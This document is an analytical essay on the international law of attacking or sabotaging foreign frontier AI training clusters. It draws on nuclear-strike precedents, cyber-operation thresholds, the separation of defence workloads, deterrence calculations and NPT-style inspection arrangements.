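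The last-chance requirement is the easiest for a government that fears a training run to meet, because the developer can copy and hide the finished weights. Schmitt applied similar reasoning to a nuclear weapon that Iran might move underground. Because nuclear weapons are so destructive, he was also willing to count a capability that Iran would soon acquire. The case for attacking a cluster fails the commitment requirement. Schmitt requires an attack that is "almost certainly going to occur", and a decision to train a model is not a decision to attack. If off-site checkpoints mean that a strike would delay the model by only a month, the strike would do little to prevent the feared attack and would be hard to call necessary.

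Only the preventive view of self-defence would let a state bomb an ordinary frontier training run, and most international lawyers reject that view. Terry Gill, a professor of military law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that it would make self-defence almost identical to preventive war. Applied to AI, it would let any government that feared a rival's next model choose when to attack.

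### What the armed attack would be

Strategists who fear a leading model mostly fear domination. A state with a far better model might outgrow its rivals economically, win over their allies or build defences that made their missiles useless, none of which is an armed attack. When Ronald Reagan announced a missile-defence programme in 1983, Soviet leaders worried that it would weaken their nuclear deterrent, but that worry gave them no right to bomb American laboratories.

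*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defence of MAIM published by AI Frontiers, claims that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". It argues that critics who call sabotage coercive mistake self-defence for aggression, because the bid for total dominance is itself coercive. This is a reasonable moral argument against racing, but it fails as a legal argument because Article 51 requires an armed attack, and a hostile ambition is not one. A missile strike on the data centre would almost certainly be an armed attack, so the state whose company was training the model would have the right of self-defence, perhaps even before the missiles landed if the strike was imminent.

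A rival could point to a more specific threat, such as a cyberattack that disabled its air defences or nuclear command system, which could well be an armed attack. But it would struggle to show that anyone had decided to launch one. The developer's managers choose to start the training run, but political leaders decide whether to attack another country, and they would normally want to know first what the finished model could do.

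The rival therefore has to make two guesses, one about the model and one about the government. A comparable problem arose in March 2026, when Secretary of State Marco Rubio justified attacking Iran partly by saying that Israel was about to strike and that Iran would respond by hitting American forces. The legal scholar Eliav Lieblich objected in Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026) that this claim doubled the uncertainty in a doctrine that already tolerates very little. His main reason for rejecting it was that the United States had helped to plan the Israeli attack, but his point about uncertainty also applies to an unfinished model.

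The rival's case would be much stronger if it obtained a government's orders to attack as soon as a model passed a certain test. Those orders would show the commitment to attack that was otherwise missing, and the completion of the run might then be the last chance to act. Even so, the rival would have to consider whether exposing the plan, or repairing the flaws that the attack relied on, would be enough to prevent it.

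In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the lawyers Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen conclude that Chinese AI development is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack or a use of force, which rules out self-defence as a US response.

### Attacks on reactors and enrichment plants

The closest precedents are attacks on plants that might have led to nuclear weapons. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor in Iraq. Israel claimed anticipatory self-defence. Twelve days later the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 487*, which strongly condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter and held that Iraq was entitled to redress. The Council imposed no sanctions.

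The site's status mattered to the Council, since Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had testified that its inspections there were working. The resolution also affirmed the right of all states to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The United States gave a broader reason for its vote. It said there was no evidence that Iraq was planning an attack, and that a state's military capacity to injure or even destroy another did not alone justify using force against that state.

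In 2007 Israel bombed a suspected reactor at Al-Kibar in Syria. Unlike Osirak, the site was undeclared, and few governments protested. Gill attributes the muted response to secrecy, since Israel did not announce the attack and Syria did not want to discuss the building. He gives the case little weight as a precedent, because a new rule of customary law can form only if states act in the belief that the law permits what they do, and Israel claimed no such right at the time.

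The argument over the June 2025 strikes on Iran was more evenly balanced. On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its obligations to cooperate with inspectors. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, missile facilities and military leaders on 13 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Both told the Security Council that they were acting in self-defence. Iran had no nuclear weapon, and in March the American director of national intelligence had reported that it was not building one. But Iran had more enriched uranium than any other state without nuclear weapons.

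Schmitt thought Israel had an arguable case. Iranian leaders had called for Israel's destruction for decades, and he thought the side making such threats should bear the risk that others would believe them. He also saw an arguable case against Israel, especially because American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet on 15 June. Gill considered the strikes unlawful because there was no sign that Iran was preparing an attack and the talks were continuing. Milanovic called Israel's use of force "almost certainly illegal". Several Western governments avoided the question. Britain, for example, told the Council that the United States had acted to reduce a serious threat, without saying whether the strikes were lawful.

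A European lawyers' association, ELDH (2026), argued after the later strikes of 2026 that enriching uranium is not an armed attack, even if it raises doubts about a state's compliance with non-proliferation rules. Whether an enrichment plant is a lawful target once war has begun is a separate question. Additional Protocol I specially protects nuclear power stations but not enrichment plants, so the ordinary test for military targets applies. Iran had enriched uranium to 60%, far beyond what power stations normally need, which suggests a military purpose, but the American finding that Iran was not building a weapon is evidence against one.

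A training run is a weaker case for force than any of these. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses and a known destructive potential, and inspectors can measure it, whereas a frontier model has many civilian uses and uncertain military ones. The developer's government is also unlikely to have threatened for decades to destroy the state that fears the model.

A strike may also leave the attacker knowing less about the program it hit. According to Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025), the strikes on Iran ended the inspectors' access, and the IAEA could no longer account for about 441 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A developer whose cluster was struck would have good reason to hide its checkpoints and its next training run.

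### What the 2026 war added

The United States' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) defended the war against Iran that began in February 2026 by citing Iranian hostility since 1979, Iran's growing missile production and the failure of negotiations. The fullest legal argument came in April, in the US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), written by its legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein. He expressly did not rely on imminence, arguing that the United States, Israel and Iran had been in an armed conflict for years, and at least since June 2025, so the United States did not have to justify each new operation afresh.

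The former State Department lawyer Brian Finucane replied in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum* (2026) that Rubinstein had confused two questions. The existence of a conflict determines which rules govern the fighting but does not show who had the right to start it. Finucane also noted that President Trump had announced the "Official END" of the June war.

The theory of an ongoing conflict would be little help to a state that feared a training run in a country with which it was at peace. In a more relevant footnote to his statement, Rubinstein argues that self-defence cannot require a state to wait until an openly hostile government has a nuclear missile ready to launch, and that the last effective opportunity to act may come before that government obtains the weapon. A strategist could say much the same about a model whose weights are easy to hide. But Rubinstein was writing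 about nuclear weapons and a government that had threatened to destroy another state, and his main argument did not depend on this point.

In March, the Institute of International Law (2026), an association of leading scholars, responded to the general claim by repeating its 2007 resolution. The Institute finds no legal basis for preventive self-defence without an actual or "manifestly imminent" attack, and holds that only the Security Council may authorise force against a more distant threat. Some lawyers disagreed, and *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) defends the war on several grounds.

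Governments were more forgiving than scholars. In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), the Israeli law professors Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen report that Canada and Australia supported the operation, while Germany, Japan and the Netherlands declined to judge its legality. Spain and Italy rejected it as unlawful, and China and Russia condemned it. Shany and Cohen think many governments may have regarded the war as "illegal but legitimate", partly because Iran had killed thousands of protesters in January. They also see signs of an older doctrine that a state could do whatever it needed to survive. They warn that governments could easily abuse either idea.

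An attack on a commercial data centre in the United States or China would probably not meet with the same tolerance, since much of that tolerance came from hostility to the Iranian government. Gill accepts that states sometimes excuse an unlawful use of force, and gives the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 as a possible example. But he says that negotiation must have been practically impossible and that the force must have gone no further than the emergency required. A government that bombed a cluster without first demanding that the rival stop the run would not meet the first condition.

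### When no state intends an attack

The self-defence argument is even weaker when the fear is that nobody will be able to control a model. An armed attack is an act by a state or an organised group against another state, and a developer that loses control of a model has not aimed an attack at anyone. In a 2003 judgment on American strikes against Iranian oil platforms, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) gave weight to the lack of evidence that Iran had aimed its mines and missiles at American ships in particular.

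The closest legal doctrine is necessity, which can excuse a state for breaking an obligation when nothing else will protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. Lawyers often cite Britain's bombing of the *Torrey Canyon*, but that was a wreck at sea, and Britain did not attack another country. Necessity cannot excuse a breach of the most fundamental rules of international law, and most lawyers count the ban on aggression among them.

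Some people who fear loss of control would therefore change the rules in advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty with an article on "Protective Actions" against states that try to build superintelligence. The proposal would allow narrowly targeted air strikes after diplomacy had failed, and would require the attackers to stop once they had removed the danger. States that joined would have consented to this in advance, though lawyers might dispute whether that consent still counted if the target objected at the time. The treaty could not create a right to bomb a state that had never joined, so its members would still need Security Council authorization to do that.

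The legal position would change if a runaway model were already causing deaths or serious damage abroad. The United States and some other countries claim a right to use force against armed groups in a state that is unwilling or unable to stop them. A victim state might try to extend that claim to a model running in a foreign data centre. But many states reject the doctrine even for armed groups, and the victim state would first have to give the host government a chance to switch the machines off.

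### Sabotage short of armed force

Sabotage raises different legal questions at each level of severity. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a sequence that begins with espionage. Next, insiders tamper with weights or training data, and hackers quietly degrade the run. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants follow, and then wider hostilities.

States have not agreed on exactly when a cyber operation becomes a use of force. Most compare its effects with those of a physical attack, so malware that destroys machinery is more likely to qualify than malware that wastes engineers' time. The usual example is Stuxnet, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges. Corn and Jensen note that many lawyers consider it a use of force, although no state has officially called it one.

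Below that level, a state may still break the rule against intervention. The ICJ has held that a prohibited intervention must be coercive and must concern matters that a state is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen think that corrupting training data would seldom be a use of force, and that whether it was an intervention would depend on its purpose. Sabotage meant to force a rival government to abandon an AI policy could be coercive, while sabotage that only made one model a little worse might not be.

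Some states, including France, hold that a cyber operation can also violate a country's sovereignty even when it is neither forcible nor coercive. Britain does not accept that sovereignty has become a separate rule of this kind in cyberspace, according to the American journal Lawfare. France could therefore consider a quiet attack on a training run unlawful while Britain considered the same attack lawful. The table gives the most likely classification of each act.

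| Act against a training run | Likely legal status |
|---|---|
| Spying on the project or copying its weights | No general ban in international law, though usually a crime in the target country |
| Corrupting data so that the model performs worse | Below the use of force; an unlawful intervention if the aim is to coerce the government |
| Malware that halts the run but damages no equipment | Probably below the use of force; perhaps a breach of sovereignty |
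| Malware that destroys chips or cooling equipment | Probably a use of force |
| Cyberattack on a power plant that causes deaths | Use of force, and probably an armed attack |
| Missile strike on the cluster | Use of force, and almost certainly an armed attack |

The difference between a use of force and an armed attack affects how the victim may respond. The ICJ reserves "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, so a state might have no right to reply with missiles if a rival destroyed its chips with malware. The United States, however, has long held that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. If a rival destroyed American chips, the two governments could disagree about whether a military response was lawful while each was deciding what to do next.

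A state that sabotages a training run might try to justify this as a countermeasure, a normally unlawful act that a state may take because another state has already broken an obligation towards it. A countermeasure must not involve force, must be proportionate to the injury and must aim to make the other state comply. Corn and Jensen conclude that Chinese AI research does not usually amount to a prohibited intervention in American affairs, so it gives the United States no earlier breach to respond to. They think carefully designed sabotage might break no rule and so not need this justification, but they stop short of recommending it.

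If the state hosting the run had agreed to limit it, breaking that agreement could allow the other parties to take countermeasures, perhaps including some kinds of sabotage. The state whose run was sabotaged could also take countermeasures if the sabotage was unlawful and the state could show who was responsible.

### A run that is openly military

Even if a defence ministry ordered and paid for a training run and everyone called it military, a rival would have no right to attack it in peacetime, because developing weapons, even very dangerous ones, is not in itself an attack. In 1986 the ICJ held that a state's armaments are limited only by rules the state has accepted, and in 1996 it declined to treat the possession of nuclear weapons as an unlawful threat in itself. Schmitt, Bridgeman and Goodman point out that the United States can reach adversaries anywhere in the world with nuclear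 weapons, and that this capability alone does not count as a threat of armed attack.

A ministry's involvement might be modest evidence that its government would use the model in a war, but it would not show that the government had decided to start one. If a government were about to launch a devastating cyberattack with a model, the intended victim could claim self-defence on the same terms whether an army had trained the model or a company had trained it for office workers.

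## What separating defence workloads changes

In peacetime a rival has no right to bomb a training cluster, whether an army or a company runs it. In wartime, the cluster's other users can determine whether an attack on it is lawful. In war or peace, they can also affect whether a rival thinks an attack is worthwhile. A government might therefore try to protect its leading cluster by moving defence workloads elsewhere. How much protection it gains depends on how completely it separates defence work from other work, and on why the rival wanted to attack.

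### Forms of separation

The most complete form of separation is a building that only the armed forces use. South Korea keeps sensitive defence documents and operational plans in a separate Defense Integrated Data Center. Just Security notes that a North Korean hack of the centre did not affect civilian data or services. Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea stole classified data* dates the break-in to September 2016. It cites a lawmaker who said the hackers took 235 gigabytes of documents, including the latest South Korean and American plan for all-out war, and that a year later the defence ministry still did not know what most of them contained. Officials confirmed the theft in October 2017, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of South Korean government computers (2016)*.

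South Korea's military also kept its internal network apart from the internet. Business Insider reports that the hackers hid in software that a South Korean security company supplied to the military and got through because one computer was connected to both networks. Separation therefore protected civilians from the attack but did not protect the military's secrets. A defence ministry that kept a copy of a frontier model's weights on its own site would have the same weakness.

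A dedicated military centre can still depend on civilian companies. South Korea's Ministry of National Defense set out plans for a wider defence cloud in its *2020 Defence White Paper*. A group of firms led by the telecoms company KT is expanding that cloud and replacing the military centre's pre-2015 equipment, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Replacement of Aging Equipment and Intelligent SW-Centered Operation*.

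In February 2023, Amazon's cloud business announced the Modular Data Center, separate and movable hardware for the US Department of Defense (AWS, 2023). Each unit is a rugged container with its own cooling, power distribution and internal network. According to AWS, the armed forces can move it by ship, rail, truck or military cargo aircraft, and with some equipment it keeps working without a network connection. Data Center Dynamics' *AWS announces modular data center for US Department of Defense customers* reports that AWS sells the units only under the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a contract worth up to $9 billion that it shares with Microsoft, Google and Oracle.

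AWS says each of its data-centre containers holds at most five racks, although customers can combine several. Frontier training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The containers therefore suit an armed force that wants to run finished software near the fighting, and moving that work out of a leading cluster would reduce the cluster's workload very little.

The dedicated military cloud lies between these two. A commercial provider reserves whole data centres for defence customers, as Microsoft does in Iowa and Virginia. The armed forces get commercial software without sharing buildings with civilian customers, though the provider may still use the same engineers and AI models for both groups.

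A cheaper form of separation reserves certain racks or halls on a shared site for defence work. Where full separation is not feasible, Buzatu recommends strict compartments of this kind for military data, models, and the software that runs them and assigns jobs to machines. Compartments limit what a hacker can reach after breaking in, but they protect much less against a missile, because the halls share a roof and often a power supply, and fire can spread between them. If an attacker cannot hit the military part of a building separately, the whole building usually counts as a military objective.

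Finally, a company or government can ban certain workloads. In autumn 2025 Microsoft cut off cloud services to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. The Israeli military had reportedly used Microsoft servers in the Netherlands to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. The Record reports that the Red Cross has urged technology companies to "prevent or minimize" military use of their civilian services. A ban costs little and can take effect at once, but is also the easiest form of separation to reverse.

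For armed forces that cannot avoid commercial sites, Just Security suggests the narrower restriction of using only data centres that do not support critical civilian services such as health care or banking. This would protect hospital patients. But it could also push defence work towards training clusters, the sites a rival already fears most, because few civilians depend on them from day to day.

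### Which reasons for attack separation removes

A rival might want to attack a leading cluster for four different reasons, and moving the defence workloads affects each of them differently.

| Reason for attack | Does separation remove it? |
|---|---|
| Armed forces use the cluster now | Yes, if the defence work has really left |
| The site hosts nuclear command functions | Yes, if those systems now run elsewhere |
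| Armed forces plan to use what the cluster produces | Only if the finished weights also stay out of military hands |
| The model may give its owner a decisive advantage | No |

Current use is the simplest case. If an air force chooses targets with a model running on the cluster, an enemy gains a military advantage by destroying the machines. Once the air force runs the model elsewhere, the enemy has to attack the new site to gain the same advantage.

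Nuclear command systems warn of a nuclear attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes an American strategy to link sensors and commanders across the armed forces and use AI to organise the incoming information. Part of the strategy connects nuclear command to this effort. A rival that knew of the strategy might suspect that a commercial training cluster hosts nuclear command systems, though the strategy does not mean that any does.

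Planned military use is harder to remove, because the armed forces may plan to use the model rather than the machines that train it. Suppose a defence ministry moves all its work off a company's cluster but still intends to adopt the next model as soon as the company finishes it. In a war, the cluster would still resemble a factory with a military order. To remove this reason, the company would have to keep the weights from the armed forces, and the government would have to refrain from taking them. The company would also have to deny the armed forces ordinary paid access, because a ministry could train a smaller model on the larger one's answers.

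American policy works against separating defence workloads, since the Department of Defense wants new commercial models within 30 days of release. A company that publishes its weights, such as DeepSeek, cannot enforce that separation.

In *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026), the ICRC proposed that states separate, as far as feasible, the infrastructure, services and products used in military operations from those used for civilian purposes. The word "products" could include AI models, which would extend the proposal beyond buildings and hardware. However, the ICRC is concerned that armed forces may come to regard a technology company's property and staff as targets because of the services the company provides during a war. It was not considering fears about what a model might do later.

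Even a complete ban on military use of the weights would not change a rival's reason to attack if the rival fears that the model will give its owner overwhelming economic power or that the owner will lose control of it.

### The duty to take precautions

The law of armed conflict places duties on the state that might be attacked as well as on the attacker. Article 58 of Additional Protocol I requires a state, "to the maximum extent feasible", to move civilians and civilian objects under its control away from military objectives, avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take other necessary precautions against the effects of attacks. *Precautions against the effects of attacks in urban areas*, an article in the ICRC's journal, says these duties have received much less attention from writers than the attacker's. They also exist in customary law, so they matter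 for states outside the Protocol, such as the United States.

Most of this work has to happen before a war. Armed forces can drive tanks out of a town when fighting approaches, but they cannot quickly rebuild a cloud system their staff depend on. McKenzie and Massingham, in *Taking care against the computer*, argue that the duty covers digital infrastructure and that states must mostly fulfil it in advance. They recommend entirely separate military and civilian networks where possible, but accept that shared cables and radio frequencies sometimes prevent this.

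"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, and a state may take the success of its military operations into account. Israel has argued that commercial clouds give it advanced chips and storage that state-owned data centres could not provide. Buzatu accepts that armed forces often buy commercial systems because they are better and quicker to deploy, and thinks the mixing will probably continue for this reason. The argument is persuasive for a small country that suddenly needs more computing during a war, but less so for a rich country with years to prepare, particularly as a ministry can run a copy of a finished model on its own chips. The ministry would still have to buy those chips, competing with the companies that build training clusters.

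McKenzie and Massingham also suggest digital markings, like the red cross on a hospital roof, which malicious code could recognise before damaging a protected system. Such a mark might keep malware aimed at an army from damaging a civilian cluster. It would not deter an attacker that wanted to halt the training run, and might help that attacker confirm that its malware had found the right machines.

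In wartime, an attacker can cite a cluster's present use as grounds for attacking it while defence workloads run there. Once those workloads are moved off the cluster, the attacker has to rely on the contested purpose test, which a commercial run with no military customer would probably not meet.

The legal gain is larger if outsiders have confirmed the move. If a state moves its defence workloads secretly, an attacker could honestly but wrongly believe they are still there. If inspectors from several countries have published a finding that no defence work remains, the attacker would need newer and better evidence to justify a strike.

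The dedicated military site becomes a much clearer target, and the people who work there face more danger. This is consistent with the law, whose purpose is to draw attacks away from civilians rather than to protect armed forces.

### The attacker's calculation after separation

A government deciding whether to attack will consider more than the law, and separation can make an attack either more or less attractive to it. In the rough formula for a preventive attack, a strike pays if:

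p × q × L + B > C

An open strike on a shared site is worthwhile for the attacker if p, the chance of a decisive advantage, exceeds 0.5. This uses the same invented numbers as before: a loss L of 100, a chance q of 0.3 that the attack works, a side gain B of 5 and a cost C of 20.

Separation reduces B to 0, because the attacker would no longer destroy any defence workloads. The effect on C is less certain. In the earlier example, a cost of 20 stood for a 10% chance of general war. Part of that chance may come from the danger that the strike hits command systems by accident and the other side mistakes this for the start of a larger attack. If so, moving those systems makes general war less likely and lowers C.

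| Situation | B | C | Chance of general war | Strike pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared site | 5 | 20 | 10% | 0.50 |
| Separated site, same cost | 0 | 20 | 10% | 0.67 |
| Separated site, somewhat lower cost | 0 | 15 | 7.5% | 0.50 |
| Separated site, half the cost | 0 | 10 | 5% | 0.33 |

Separation protects the cluster if C falls by less than B. With these numbers, the chance of general war must fall by less than 2.5 percentage points. If that chance falls by more, the government has made its training site safer to attack, and a rival that was deterred might now attack it.

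The effect probably depends on which workloads leave. Moving a system that manages spare parts would hardly change a rival's fear of general war, so C would stay close to 20 and the cluster would be slightly safer. Moving nuclear command systems could reduce C greatly. The 2018 US nuclear posture review listed attacks on nuclear command and warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead to a nuclear response. But it also listed attacks on civilian infrastructure, so a rival could not assume that bombing a purely civilian cluster was safe.

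Other effects could raise or lower the threshold. Bombing an openly civilian site might bring wider condemnation and sanctions. If that raised C to 25, a strike would be worthwhile only if p exceeded 0.83. But the site might also lose the air defences that protected its military users. If q rose from 0.3 to 0.4 while C stayed at 20, the threshold would return to 0.5, cancelling the protection gained from separation.

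Covert sabotage has no side gain in the example, so separation cannot make it less attractive by reducing B. Separation might even make sabotage more attractive, because malware planted on a shared site could spread to military systems and look like an act of war. If separation removed that risk and cut the cost of sabotage from 2 to 1, the threshold would fall from 0.2 to 0.1.

Separation matters most when the attacker cares more about the defence workloads than about the model. Suppose two countries are already at war, so the attacker loses only 10 by striking, and the defence workloads on a site are worth 15 to it as a target. A strike is then worthwhile even if the attacker thinks the training run is harmless. After separation, it is worthwhile only if p exceeds 0.33. In March 2026, Iran justified its strikes by the support data centres gave to enemy forces and said nothing about future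 models. A government in that position might well have less reason to attack a separated site.

Among governments that fear the model, the table's figures make a difference only to those that put the chance of a decisive advantage between about a third and two thirds. A government that puts it at 2% would not strike in any of the four situations, and one that puts it at 80% would strike in all of them.

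A government might be tempted to leave some command systems beside its leading cluster on purpose, to deter an attack. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that states can make their threats of retaliation more credible by placing assets near civilian populations, so that an attack seems more likely to escalate. Command systems beside a training cluster could have a similar effect, but only if the rival knew they were there. They would also be lawful targets in a war, and placing them there would conflict with the duty to take precautions. If deterrence failed, the arrangement would make a larger war more likely.

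### Telling military AI from civilian AI

Separation reassures a rival only if the rival can tell military computing from civilian. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look alike and both are spread through a country's economy and armed forces. Inspectors who saw enough to check an agreement would also learn military or commercial secrets. Nuclear inspections avoid this problem because inspecting a power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

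Vaynman and Volpe think AI will make some other technologies harder to classify as military or civilian. A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life-support systems, so it may look more like a cargo ship. They also expect AI to cut the time it takes to convert civilian systems to military use from months to hours, because developers can retrain a model for a new task.

But they do not think the blurring is inevitable, because governments' choices also affect how easily outsiders can tell two technologies apart. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. Both governments then put their missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while the space agencies kept liquid-fuelled rockets above ground to lift heavier loads. These choices made the two kinds of rocket easier to distinguish, though neither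 was meant to help inspectors.

Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose that governments concentrate on keeping military systems recognisable instead of trying to control AI as a whole. They recommend an "AI cartel", a small group of leading states and companies that would set common standards for military AI and impose stricter conditions on outsiders. Members might put a digital watermark in every military system, use special chips for military work, and develop military AI on networks with no outside connection. Regular audits would check for the required features. Countries that wanted military AI or security guarantees from members would have to accept the same standards.

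They consider a cartel more promising than rules imposed by one country because AI development has few choke points. As evidence, they cite DeepSeek's progress despite American chip controls. That argument is stronger for finished models than for frontier training, which needs large numbers of advanced chips from very few plants. They also doubt that a deal between two powers would be enough, because other governments and private companies have important capabilities.

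Companies might join for commercial reasons. Certified wood sells at higher prices, and some large shops stock only certified wood. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year. In the Kimberley Process, which is meant to keep diamonds that finance wars off the market, governments provide customs checks that companies could not carry out alone. These examples concern goods that officials can examine at a border, whereas a developer can send a model abroad as a file.

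The proposal would help a state show which of its systems are military, but a missing watermark would not prove that a system is civilian, because a state that wanted to cheat could leave the mark out. Help Net Security describes how inspectors measured neutron emissions to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one with an identical first stage. A model's weights give no comparable signal of how the model will be used.

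Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that states would be tempted to cheat. They argue that a cartel could still work, but only if a secret lead would be short and bring limited benefits, the rules don't force companies to reveal information that would weaken them, and the first state to build AGI doesn't gain an advantage large enough to eliminate its adversaries.

A government that fears a leading training run believes that this last condition is false. Vaynman and Volpe's cartel could make it easier to confirm that a cluster runs no defence workloads, which would help establish that B is 0. It offers little reassurance about p or L, because the proposal assumes that no model will be as decisive as the rival fears. The cartel would therefore be more useful between governments that regard AI as an important technology with many military uses than between governments that expect a single model to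 settle their rivalry.

### Returning a civilian cluster to military work

A rival may accept that a cluster is civilian today but doubt that it will stay civilian, because engineers can switch the chips from training a commercial model to analysing intercepted messages by loading different software and data.

Other obstacles take longer to remove. The armed forces need a secure connection for classified data, staff with security clearances, and official approval of the site. A remote training site may also be poorly suited to work that needs an answer in seconds. But a government at war could waive its own security rules, and slow connections matter little for jobs such as searching a large archive or training a military model.

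Inspections help only if they are frequent enough. If engineers could convert the cluster to military use in two days and inspectors came once a month on a known date, the armed forces could use it for nearly four weeks before anyone noticed. Unannounced visits would shorten that period, but inspectors would have to check what the chips were computing, since the building would look the same after the conversion.

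A company's promise to refuse military work also gives limited reassurance. Buzatu reports that OpenAI removed its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and that Google dropped its pledge against AI for weapons and some kinds of surveillance in February 2025. From late 2024, Meta gave defence agencies access to its models under special arrangements, although its public policy still prohibited military use. No war forced any of the three companies to change course. A rival would therefore be unwise to treat a company's policy as a lasting limit on what a cluster may be used for.

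A government could make a cluster's return to military work slower and easier to see by removing the site's classified network connections, employing no cleared staff there, and passing a law that required a public vote before officials could requisition the machines. A rival would then have some warning of the cluster's return, but much less warning of the model's military use, because the developer could copy the finished weights to a military site while the cluster remained entirely civilian.

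## Rules that apply to the training run instead of the building

If a rival fears a model, learning that the cluster runs no defence workloads does little to reassure it. Rules on the training run, such as a limit on its size or a right to inspect it, might reassure the rival more. Governments have dealt with a similar problem in nuclear energy for more than half a century, because the machines that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs.

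### How inspectors keep track of uranium

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that easily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most power stations need 3–5%, and bombs normally need about 90%. An operator can reach either level with the same type of centrifuge, so an inspector can learn little about the building's purpose from how it looks.

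Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), nearly all states without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) track their nuclear material. Each state declares the sites where it holds such material and how much is there. Inspectors measure the stocks, seal containers, install cameras and take dust samples that reveal how far anyone has enriched uranium at the site. They then work out a balance:

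missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 500 kg, ships 480 kg and has 1,015 kg left, 5 kg is missing. Small gaps are normal because some uranium sticks to pipes and measurements are imperfect.

The IAEA judges how serious a gap is against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For uranium enriched to 20% or more, this is 25 kg of uranium-235, and inspectors aim to detect a diversion of such material within about a month.

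Negotiators also estimate breakout time, which is how long a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb if it abandoned its limits. The effort depends on the starting material, and engineers measure it in separative work units:

W = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

P, T and F are the kilograms of product, waste and starting material, and p, t and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each. Suppose a state wants 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, which contains 25 kg of uranium-235, and its centrifuges do 5,000 units of work a year.

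| Starting material | Amount needed | Work needed | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.7% | About 6 tonnes | 5,360 units | 13 months |
| Power-station fuel, 4% | 750 kg | 1,380 units | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to 60% | 49 kg | 62 units | 5 days |

The figures are calculated for waste containing 0.3%, 0.7% and 20% uranium-235 respectively, and exclude the time needed to build the bomb. Most of the enrichment work is in the early stages, so a stock of partly enriched uranium shortens breakout far more than its enrichment level suggests.

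The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran therefore capped enrichment at 3.67%, the stockpile of enriched uranium at 300 kg, and the number of first-generation centrifuges used for enrichment at about 5,000. American officials calculated that these limits together would keep breakout time at a year or more. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60%.

Inspectors can account only for the material they know about. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while accepting regular inspections of its declared sites. The IAEA responded with an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but some states have not accepted it.

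### Military uses the treaty allows

The NPT does not divide nuclear activity into civilian and military. It forbids states without nuclear weapons to make nuclear explosives, but the IAEA's standard inspection agreement lets them withdraw material from inspection for a military use that involves no explosion, such as fueling submarines. The state must tell the IAEA, promise not to use the material for weapons, and return it to inspection when the military use ends.

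No state had used this provision before Australia and Brazil opened talks with the IAEA about their submarine plans. Australia's plan relies on American and British submarine reactors that burn weapon-grade uranium, so the fuel in one submarine would contain several significant quantities. Australia intends to receive the reactors as sealed units, which would make the fuel hard to remove.

A rule on AI could similarly forbid a particular kind of model and leave armed forces free to use others. Nobody would then have to decide whether a commercial training run with one defence customer is military. But the submarine provision creates a gap in inspection that a dishonest state could exploit, and armed forces that wanted to keep their AI chips secret would probably ask for a similar exemption.

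The United States and China are recognised nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, so neither has to accept inspection of all its nuclear material. Both voluntarily let the IAEA inspect some civilian sites. An AI agreement on the NPT model would therefore subject the two leading AI powers to a kind of inspection that has mostly applied to other countries.

### A list of sites that neither side may attack

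An agreement between India and Pakistan protects their nuclear sites without restricting what the sites produce. During the 1980s Pakistan feared that India would bomb its enrichment plant at Kahuta, as Israel had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. On 31 December 1988 the two countries agreed not to take part in, or encourage, any action meant to destroy or damage each other's nuclear installations. The agreement took effect in January 1991.

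The agreement covers sites according to what they do. It includes power and research reactors, plants that make fuel, enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and other places that hold nuclear fuel or large amounts of radioactive material. A site does not need a civilian purpose to qualify, so an enrichment plant has the same protection whether its uranium goes to a power station or a bomb. Neither government had to admit to a weapons programme or prove that it had none.

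Every 1 January since 1992, India and Pakistan have given each other the coordinates of their nuclear sites. The exchange includes no inspections, and each country reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list. Neither is known to have attacked a listed site, though they fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999 and exchanged air and missile strikes in May 2025.

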